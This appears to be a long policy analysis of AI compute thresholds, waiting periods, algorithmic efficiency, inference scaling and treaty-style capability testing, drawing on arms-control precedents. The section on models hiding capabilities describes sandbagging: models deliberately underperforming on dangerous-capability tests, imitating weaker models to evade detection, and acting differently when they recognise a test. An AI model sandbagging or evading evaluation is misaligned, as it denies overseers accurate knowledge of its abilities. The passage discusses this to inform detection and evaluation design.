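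Whether a new model has to wait can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose an agency decides that a model is significantly stronger if it scores 20 percent higher on some agreed scale. A developer could train four models, each 10 percent better than the last. The fourth would be 46 percent better than the starting point, but if each model only had to be compared with its predecessor, none would have to wait. An agency could prevent this, much as SALT II did with its fixed date, by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

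Anthropic's own version of the rule has a different trigger, since the company promises to wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Any advance would count, even a small one, so the rule would cover all four models in the example. But it would not apply to a company whose models are behind the frontier until that company caught up.

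The waiting period also needs a defined start. Developers often continue post-training for months, so "after training" could mean after the first long stage or after the last adjustment. If every version counted as the same model, as the Commission treats the original developer's updates, a company could wait once and then improve the model freely. But counting every version as new would restart the waiting period after even a minor repair.

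Forecasts of how long the waiting period would delay AI progress depend on these definitions. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027, which Lifland calls generous. The delay would be shorter if only large jumps counted.

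Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for. A longer wait would widen that gap, so the number of days matters as well as the definition of a stronger model.

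### Is compute the right unit?

The table compares what each instrument counts.

| Instrument | What it counts | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training compute | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reporting |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, including later changes | 10^26 operations | Safety and reporting duties |
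| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Training compute and its cost, or distillation from a frontier model | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or $5 million for distillation | Safety and reporting duties |
| Proposed superintelligence treaty | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 added to old ones | Ban |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Capabilities | None | Ban |
| Amodei's plan | Days since training, for a much stronger model | 60 to 90 days | Delay |

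Compute has practical advantages that the last two units lack. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run begins, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. European lawmakers relied on this when they required developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will. California's definition likewise covers someone who has begun training and intends to pass the threshold. Officials can therefore act before the model exists, and they do not have to agree on what intelligence is or how to test for it.

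The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a proxy for risk. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari also says that training compute does not determine capability for today's leading models, but still considers the thresholds useful as a first screen.

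That conclusion fits the European threshold better than the proposed treaty. The Commission can correct a misleading count because it can designate a model below the threshold and hear arguments about a model above it. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP but could not correct for a dangerous model trained with less compute, which is why its drafters also want to restrict research.

Some weaknesses come from the counting rule and have little to do with the unit. Ansari describes four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a highly capable model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge an already trained model. These three work only if the earlier training is not counted, so a rule that counted it would cover them, provided developers had to disclose where their models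 came from. The fourth technique is to use more computation when running the model. This adds nothing to training compute, so no rule about whose training counts can cover it.

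## How do better algorithms and more computation in use weaken a training limit?

Even a rule that counted every developer's share of a model's training would weaken over time. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, and a finished model can often produce better results if it computes for longer. Models under a fixed limit therefore become more capable. The 1972 freeze on launchers had the same weakness once engineers could fit several warheads to one missile.

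### How a fixed limit loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. After n years, a developer who trains up to a limit of C can build a model that would have needed C × g^n in the base year. This figure, the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since the base year, is the model's effective compute. To keep blocking the same capability, the parties would have to lower the limit to C ÷ g^n.

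If g is 3, the gain over three years is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A limit of 10^25 FLOP then allows models that once took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows the results for other values of g.

| Yearly factor g | After three years, a 10^25 limit admits what once took | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
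| 2 | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^19 |

The proposed superintelligence treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest runs probably used in 2025. Developers could match those runs without exceeding the limit in a little over four years if g is 3, or in two years if g is 10. This is a strong reason to restrict research on algorithms as well, as the drafters propose, since no other part of the treaty affects g.

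Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 a year. Together they cut the cost of reaching that capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year, so more and more people can afford it. The paper concludes that inspectors must either monitor a growing amount of compute or start by monitoring a large amount.

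Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. A threshold has to rise with that growth if it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, but a limit meant to keep everyone below a particular capability has to fall.

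### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

To estimate g, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, explains why the data are poor. Developers often keep their compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on any test, which makes it hard to compare models released many years apart.

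The early estimates were fairly low. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times, or nearly 3 times a year, which became the standard figure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of that work, Ho and Besiroglu concluded that better algorithms had still mattered less than the growth in compute.

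The standard figure was never precise, and with updated data its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 a year. The statistical model also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that this assumption is false and could greatly bias the result in either direction.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability. Its main method gives a sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with intervals for different families of models ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold. As a check, the researchers looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. These comparisons gave yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers call this method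 quite unreliable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, whose researchers drafted the superintelligence treaty, uses a similar method. For each level of capability, it tracks the model that reached that level with the least compute so far, and fits a line to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The average rate, using subjective weights, is about 60× a year, which would halve the requirement every two months. The median is only 16×, and the post's overall guess is 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

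Such lines often rest on a handful of models, so one unusual release can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line drawn through only these two models would show a fivefold gain each month, which compounds to more than 200 million times in a year.

Anson Ho, who worked on the standard estimate, now gives a best guess of 10 a year in the Epoch AI article, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports a range of 3 to 60.

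The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The older estimate of 3 a year measures only the first long stage of training, while several of the newer ones include some gains from post-training. The broader estimates are more relevant to a limit, because a developer trying to reach a known capability with little compute can use any method. But they are less certain, because developers publish very little about the compute they use in post-training. No estimate is good enough to support a fixed timetable for lowering a limit. If a timetable assumed a g of 3 and the true figure were 10, the limit would be about 37 times too high after three years.

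### Do the gains depend on scale?

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains.

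The most important change was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute: it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The researchers extended this trend to the larger training runs of 2023 and added the gain from a later correction to how developers balance model size against training data. These two changes accounted for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000.

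If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few known ideas at increasing scale. A limit would stop that growth in scale, so g under a limit could be well below the g that researchers measured while compute was growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say restrictions on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A limit might therefore weaken more slowly than the formula suggests.

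The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The study's largest model had 29 million weights, so it extrapolates across several orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real systems. It did not test better training data, and it stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of gains. Epoch AI considers data at least as important. Capabilities have kept rising while training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than larger scale does. A limit on training compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

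The measured rate of progress also depends on the older algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers with one modern improvement. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. Parties that wanted to adjust a limit for efficiency would have to agree on the baseline.

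AI could also speed up the research that raises g. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens when AI does a growing share of AI research while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments holds research back. Gundlach and colleagues' results point to such a shortage, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

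If g stays high, the problem eventually becomes detecting the training runs. If g is 10 a year, training that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 10^22 by 2029, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in about a week. If g is 3 a year, the same drop would take until about 2033. *The Closing Window* points out that governments could respond at first by lowering the threshold, but that this would no longer work once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model. Scale-dependent gains would delay that point, because they save less in smaller training runs.

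### Falling prices measure something else

Roodman and Bye (September 2026) reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score had fallen about 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, the model o3 could score 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

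This is the cost of running a model, so it cannot be used as g in the formula for a training limit. With 13 in place of 3, the formula would lower a 10^25 limit to about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years, about 80 times lower than with 3. Running costs also fall when chips improve or companies compete harder on price. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a capability nobody else offers.

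Running costs can even fall without any saving in training compute. Training a model with 40 billion weights on 150 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training one with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion, but the smaller model costs about a tenth as much to run. If it scored as well, the price per answer would fall about tenfold while the training count stayed the same.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Tadepalli uses as an input, isolated the part of the price decline that comes from better software. After removing the effect of better hardware from the prices of models with public weights, they estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed science score fell about 3.2-fold a year. That rate is close to the older estimate for training, but it measures the efficiency of running models.

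Even whether prices fall depends on what the buyer is paying for. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculates that quality-adjusted prices per token roughly halved over a year in 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' use of more tokens outweighed the lower price of each one. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to get an old result, while many buyers were paying for models that did much more computation per task.

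### How distillation gets around the count

Distillation also saves training compute. The teacher, a stronger model, may have needed an enormous training run to learn to solve difficult problems, but the student trains on the teacher's worked solutions.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that researchers usually count only the compute used to train the student model. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore comes from compute used earlier to train the larger model, which they don't count toward the student's total.

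At the DistilBERT ratio, a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could pass most of its ability to a student trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the proposed treaty's ceiling of 10^24. The ratio comes from a small model of an earlier generation and may not hold for current ones. But the treaty would leave existing models in use, so many strong teachers would be available.

Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind. It cannot by itself take them beyond the best teacher model, so it would not defeat a limit that was in place before anyone trained a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, a limit on new training does much less to stop others from catching up.

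A rule could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but inspectors would need to know that there was a teacher. Training takes the same number of operations whether a person or a model wrote the text, so counting operations does not reveal whether there was a teacher. Ansari's paper on hardware finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers reported. None had an independent technical way to check whether distillation had got around a threshold.

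### One model, many levels of capability

Training determines a model's weights, but what the model can do also depends on how much computation it uses on each task. A model can use more computation in three main ways.

The model can reason for longer. It builds on each intermediate step it writes, so it can break a problem into parts or notice a mistake. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to do this well.

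The model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a difficult programming problem in 2 percent of attempts has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100. Repeated attempts work well for programs, because a computer can run each one and keep whichever passes the tests. When nobody can check the answers, the user can pick the most common one, but more attempts will not help if the model usually makes the same mistake.

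Software can also turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop, giving it tools such as a web browser and storing its notes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. It will finish the task without error only about 8 percent of the time. If the software detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the success rate rises to about 88 percent with no change to the weights. Ansari argues that an agent's capability comes from this software as much as from the model.

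According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, accuracy tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. The best way to use this compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the quality of the base model. For early language models, it made more sense to use compute for better training than for generating many weak answers.

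A model's capability therefore varies with the computation used to run it, even though its training compute is fixed. A user who pays for a quick reply and a laboratory that spends a thousand times as much on each problem can get very different results from the same weights.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, explained what this means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Training thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from the great majority that could not. This works only if models below the threshold stay less capable than those above it. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it uses 10,000 times the usual computation when it runs, since a tenfold increase in computation in use has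 often improved performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in training computation.

Someone with a few important problems could use 100,000 times the normal computation on those alone and run the model normally for everything else. The gains are largest for tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and for tasks that take people a long time. A model below the threshold could therefore match models above it at finding flaws in software but remain behind them at other work.

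Ord identified plateaus as the main obstacle at the time. Many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation. In the formula for repeated attempts, a model with no chance of solving a problem on one try still has none after a million. Giving an older model 100,000 times as much computation might waste most of it. But plateaus move as researchers find better methods. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, with performance still rising.

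Counting the computation used after training would not easily fix the threshold. Ord points out that the threshold would then regulate how people use a dangerous object, rather than the object itself. The same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ansari finds that the European, American and British thresholds do not cover computation in use, and that even the most detailed defence of the European threshold does not solve this problem.

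Ord suggests a possible compromise: keep the threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models in general, and set a lower one, such as 10^24, for those post-trained to benefit from large amounts of computation in use. Officials could then classify a model before anyone used it, but Ord concedes that the rules would be more complex and less clear.

A lower threshold for models trained to reason would also have become outdated quickly. Most leading developers now train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of the models that matter and the higher one to very few. A model could also change groups after release. A company could release a base model trained with 10^25 FLOP and no reasoning training, and a customer could add the reasoning training later with far less compute. The rule would need to specify who then becomes responsible.

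### What has happened since

Later evidence supports Ord's main claim but complicates the forecast behind it. Ord thought that the first stage of training might have stopped growing, with most new computation going into use. Developers have instead increased several kinds of computation at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 was stronger than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but took less training compute, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI did not expect training compute to fall again with GPT-6.

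Epoch AI also found that, on some tests, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer. It estimates that, on tests of science and mathematics, the early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the training compute. These models cost much more to run, and Zhu's finding about the price of completed tasks suggests that heavy computation in use has since become normal.

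Reinforcement learning falls partly within a training limit. The model generates huge numbers of attempts during this stage, and a cumulative rule like the European one counts that computation as training. The rule excludes only the computation used later, when people run the model.

Training and use are becoming harder to separate, because developers can turn one into the other. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. A network suggested moves, and a search program used it thousands of times per turn to look further ahead. Together they played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves they chose together, put the improved network back into the search, and repeated the cycle. Ord warns that language models might improve very rapidly in the same way, if they reason at length and are then trained on the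 results.

A company may train a new model on answers that an earlier model produced for paying customers. It did not count the computation that generated those answers as training, because the model was in ordinary use at the time. A strict counting rule would add that computation to the new model's total, while a loose one would let the company accumulate training data outside the limit.

High running costs offer some temporary protection, because few people can afford 10,000 times the normal computation. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a result that takes $10,000 of computation today would cost less than $5 in three years. The decline tends to slow as a capability ages, so the real cost would probably be higher, but many more people could still afford it.

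### The comparison with warheads and bombers

An outside observer can count a trained model, like a missile in a silo, without knowing what it carries. The START negotiators therefore attributed a number of warheads to each missile type, with the 40 percent rule as a minimum for new missiles. Bombers are an even closer match because they normally carry no weapons, just as a stored model uses no computation, and crews can load them differently for each mission.

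Attribution worked for these weapons because each had a physical maximum. A missile's throw-weight limits how many warheads it can deliver, and the weight a bomber can lift limits how many weapons it can carry. The parties could attribute the maximum, or a known fraction of it, and be sure that the actual load was no higher. To exceed the maximum, a country had to build and test something new, which the other side had a good chance of seeing.

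A model has no equivalent of throw-weight. Its owner can let it reason for a minute or a month, and can change that time from one question to the next. The nearest thing to a maximum is the plateau where more computation stops helping. That plateau depends on the method as well as the model, so a better method can raise it after the model has been counted, without any change to the weights. A similar problem under START would have been a missile that was counted at three warheads but might later have carried thirty because someone had published a new way to pack them.

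The number of copies has no fixed maximum either. Each missile takes a factory months to build, and START counted every deployed one, but copying a model's weights takes almost no effort and adds nothing to its training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it.

With a fixed supply of chips, a company that uses 100 times as much computation on each task can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Ord therefore expects heavy computation in use to make models with public weights less dangerous, since someone who downloads one must still pay to run it. Smaller models weaken that protection. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading ones. The limit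 also depends on how many chips the operator has. A company with a hundred thousand chips and a hobbyist with one could hold identical weights, with the same training compute on record.

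## Could a test of one model decide how its whole class is counted?

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so whatever one copy can do with a given amount of computation, the others can do too. SALT II relied on a similar fact about missiles. Once a type had flown with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted toward the MIRV ceilings. Negotiators could likewise let a test of one AI model decide how related models are counted.

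No published proposal seems to do this in full, but a rule could count every model in a class as having a listed capability once any one of them has shown it under agreed test conditions. A model's owner could avoid this by showing that the model lacks the capability. Models that join the class later would count from the day they exist. A limit, such as a ban on release, could then apply to every model that counts.

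If a test of one model decided how its whole class is counted, a new test result could change the count for the whole class when someone finds a better way to prompt the model or equip it with tools, whereas a count of training compute would stay the same.

The parties would need a short list of precisely defined capabilities. Companies already write such definitions for themselves. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI used automated tests and expert assessments to judge its GPT-6 Astra model. A company can decide for itself how many systems count as "many", but two rivals would have to agree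 on a number, such as three out of ten named programs.

### What takes the place of a flight test

The equivalent of the flight test would be a capability evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. The other side could watch a flight test, but a developer can evaluate a model unobserved in its own data centre. The result also depends heavily on how the testers set up the evaluation.

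*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the budget matters. The researchers, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, let leading models use far more tokens than usual and submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from the larger budgets on five sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
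|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The hacking results matter more for a list of dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that budget are only a lower bound on what they could do. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss some of the progress between generations.

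On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by about 25 percentage points when testers told the models whether each answer was right, and by about 9 when they did not. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test without feedback would probably understate the danger.

A low budget can also distort comparisons between models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, with and without a cap of $0.80 per challenge. Removing the cap raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 18.8 percentage points but that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only 2.6, because GPT-5.5 needed less than $0.80 for most of the challenges it could solve. A test with that cap would therefore understate Opus 4.8's ability much more than GPT-5.5's. On a different exercise, in which models investigated a past attack, the most expensive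 runs did not necessarily score best.

The European Union's code of practice for models with systemic risk is a starting point for agreeing on test conditions. According to *AI Act Documents*, developers who sign the code must test a model with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it, and with the tools its users are likely to give it. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A treaty would need to turn these principles into fixed budgets, tools and numbers of attempts.

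### Should a class count at its best result?

There is a good reason to count models at their best test result, as START did with new missiles. A model may fail because it ran out of tokens or because the tester wrote a poor prompt, but a genuine success shows that the model can do the task. If the parties averaged the results, an owner could lower the count by running more bad tests.

Some successes are luck, however. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's ability only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, usually out of five. A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time has about a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only about a 2 percent chance of succeeding at least twice. A model that solves the task half the time has about an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least twice.

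Requiring two successes would suit some capabilities better than others. An attacker who can try 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of at least one success with the model that solves the task 5 percent of the time. If attempts are easy to repeat and the attacker can recognise success, one success in five runs should be enough to count. If a failed attempt sets the attacker back or gives them away, the parties could reasonably require more than one.

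The parties would also have to set a budget for the test and count the best result achieved within it, much as START calculated throw-weight over a fixed distance. A budget in dollars might work better than one in tokens. As models get cheaper to run, the same sum buys more computation, so the test would keep pace with what an attacker can afford. The amount should depend on which attackers the parties worry about, because a government can spend far more than a criminal gang. If a model only just fails and its score is still rising when the budget runs out, the parties could count it as having passed.

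### When a model hides what it can do

Unlike a missile, a model can deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Other researchers found that some models underperformed strategically without being told to. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during the test than in ordinary use, so evaluators have reason to make tests resemble real work.

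Psychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. A patient who really cannot remember will do about as well as someone guessing at random, so one who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured options in certain positions rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the second of four shuffled options gets about a quarter right, as a guesser would, so the check does not catch it.

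Evaluators could look for such patterns in the answers, but the paper on option order warns that a sophisticated model might imitate an honest model's pattern as well as its score. It also cites an auditing exercise in which models evaded score-based detection by imitating weaker models. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by its Mythos 5.1 model in 2026, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding is only as reliable as the detection methods.

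Sandbagging undermines the type rule more when an owner seeks an exemption than when a class is being counted. A single convincing success is enough to make a class count, and a model cannot produce one by underperforming. An owner seeking an exemption has to show that a model fails, which the model can fake. So an exemption should require more than poor scores. Evaluators with access to the weights could fine-tune the model on similar tasks, or add random noise to it, which has recovered hidden abilities in some experiments.

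### Three ways to draw the class

The rule also depends on how the parties define a class. They could define it by descent, so that it includes every model developed from the same base model's weights. They could also use the product families that developers declare, or group models with similar scores on agreed tests. The table applies each definition to four cases, assuming that one model has already shown a listed capability.

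| Case | Same base model | Declared product family | Similar measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned copy | Caught, even if fine-tuning removed the capability | Caught only if its maker puts it in the family | Caught after testing, unless fine-tuning lowered its general scores |
| A smaller distilled model | Missed, because it has new weights | Caught if the developer includes it, even if it is harmless; missed if a rival made it | Caught if its scores stay close to the teacher's; a narrow skill may escape notice |
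| The same model with a larger run-time budget | Caught | Caught if it has the same family name | May land in a different class from the same model on a small budget |
| Two separately trained models with similar scores | Kept apart, so the second needs its own test | Kept apart unless one developer groups them | Grouped, even if only one has the capability |

Shared descent is the best reason to presume that models share a capability, because related models have most of their training in common. A rule based on descent also covers a model run with the larger run-time budget, since the weights are the same. But the rule can include too much if a test result applies to a model's ancestors as well as its descendants. Suppose a company spends heavily on fine-tuning a base model for biology, and the result passes a listed test. If all its relatives are then counted, they will include the base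 model and thousands of copies that other people have fine-tuned for translation or customer service.

The parties could prevent this by making the presumption depend on the size of the change. If light fine-tuning produced the capability, the base model should count too, because anyone who has that model could repeat the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning was extensive, only the new model and its descendants should count. Compute is an imperfect measure of the size of the change, though. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that fine-tuning can make a large difference to performance on narrow tasks. In their example, all three families of models were fine-tuned with less than a tenth of the original training compute.

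Product families are easy to identify, but the developer decides what goes into them, much as the Soviet Union could call the SS-25 a version of the SS-13. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the July versions remained in use in other products under the same names. Anthropic gave one underlying model two product names, with different safeguards. Classes based on names would therefore combine OpenAI's different releases and separate Anthropic's identical weights.

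OpenAI's practice shows that related models do not always belong at the same risk level. The company began treating gpt-5-thinking as "High", one level below Critical, for biological and chemical risk in August 2025, but it did not treat any of its faster Instant models that way until May 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In July 2026, however, it treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

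OpenAI also sold GPT-5.5 Pro, which it described as the same model running more computation in parallel. According to the blog 4o4-ai, OpenAI ran the default evaluations on ordinary GPT-5.5 and generally treated its safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro. A rule that counts models by descent would put both versions in one class, but START's approach would also require testing the more powerful setting, because Pro might pass a test that ordinary GPT-5.5 fails.

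Measured capability is the only definition that reliably groups two models with separate origins. But it is a weak basis for the type rule, because a high general score does not prove that a model has a particular dangerous skill. If one company's model passed the hacking test, a competitor's model with similar general scores would also count, even though nobody had shown that it could hack. It would be fairer to treat similar scores as a reason to test the competitor's model.

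The most workable class would therefore include models related by descent, plus distilled models that their developers trained heavily on a member's outputs. This definition still relies on developers to disclose their training data.

### California's "covered model derivative"

California's legislature wrote a legal rule based on descent in 2024. It passed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to any "covered model derivative", a term with four parts:

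- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with later changes other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

A fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing unreasonable risks of mass casualties or comparable harm. Before training began, that developer also needed a written plan for testing the risks of both the model and its derivatives.

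The bill would have covered the same model with a larger run-time budget, because it was an unmodified copy. A distilled model, or a separately trained model with similar scores, was not a copy and would have counted only if its own training met the thresholds for a covered model.

Read literally, the definition oddly left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, unless they fitted another part of the list. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25, so the clause on fine-tuning covered only copies fine-tuned with between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If computing became three times cheaper, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $10 million and that range would disappear. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations figure, but the bill gave it no power to lower the dollar figure.

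An earlier version of the bill, from May 2024, had also used measured capability. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have caught later models that reached the same level with less compute. The final bill dropped this provision. In his veto message, Newsom said a key question was whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. The type rule would use evidence of risk, since a test would establish the capability, and descent would then determine which other models count.

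A rule in the European code works in the opposite direction, letting a model benefit from a related model's safety assessment. If a developer has shown that one model's risks are acceptable, it can do less testing on another that is "similarly safe or safer". The second model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would. If the first model no longer counts as safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or do the full assessment it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it need not repeat all the work for Sonnet.

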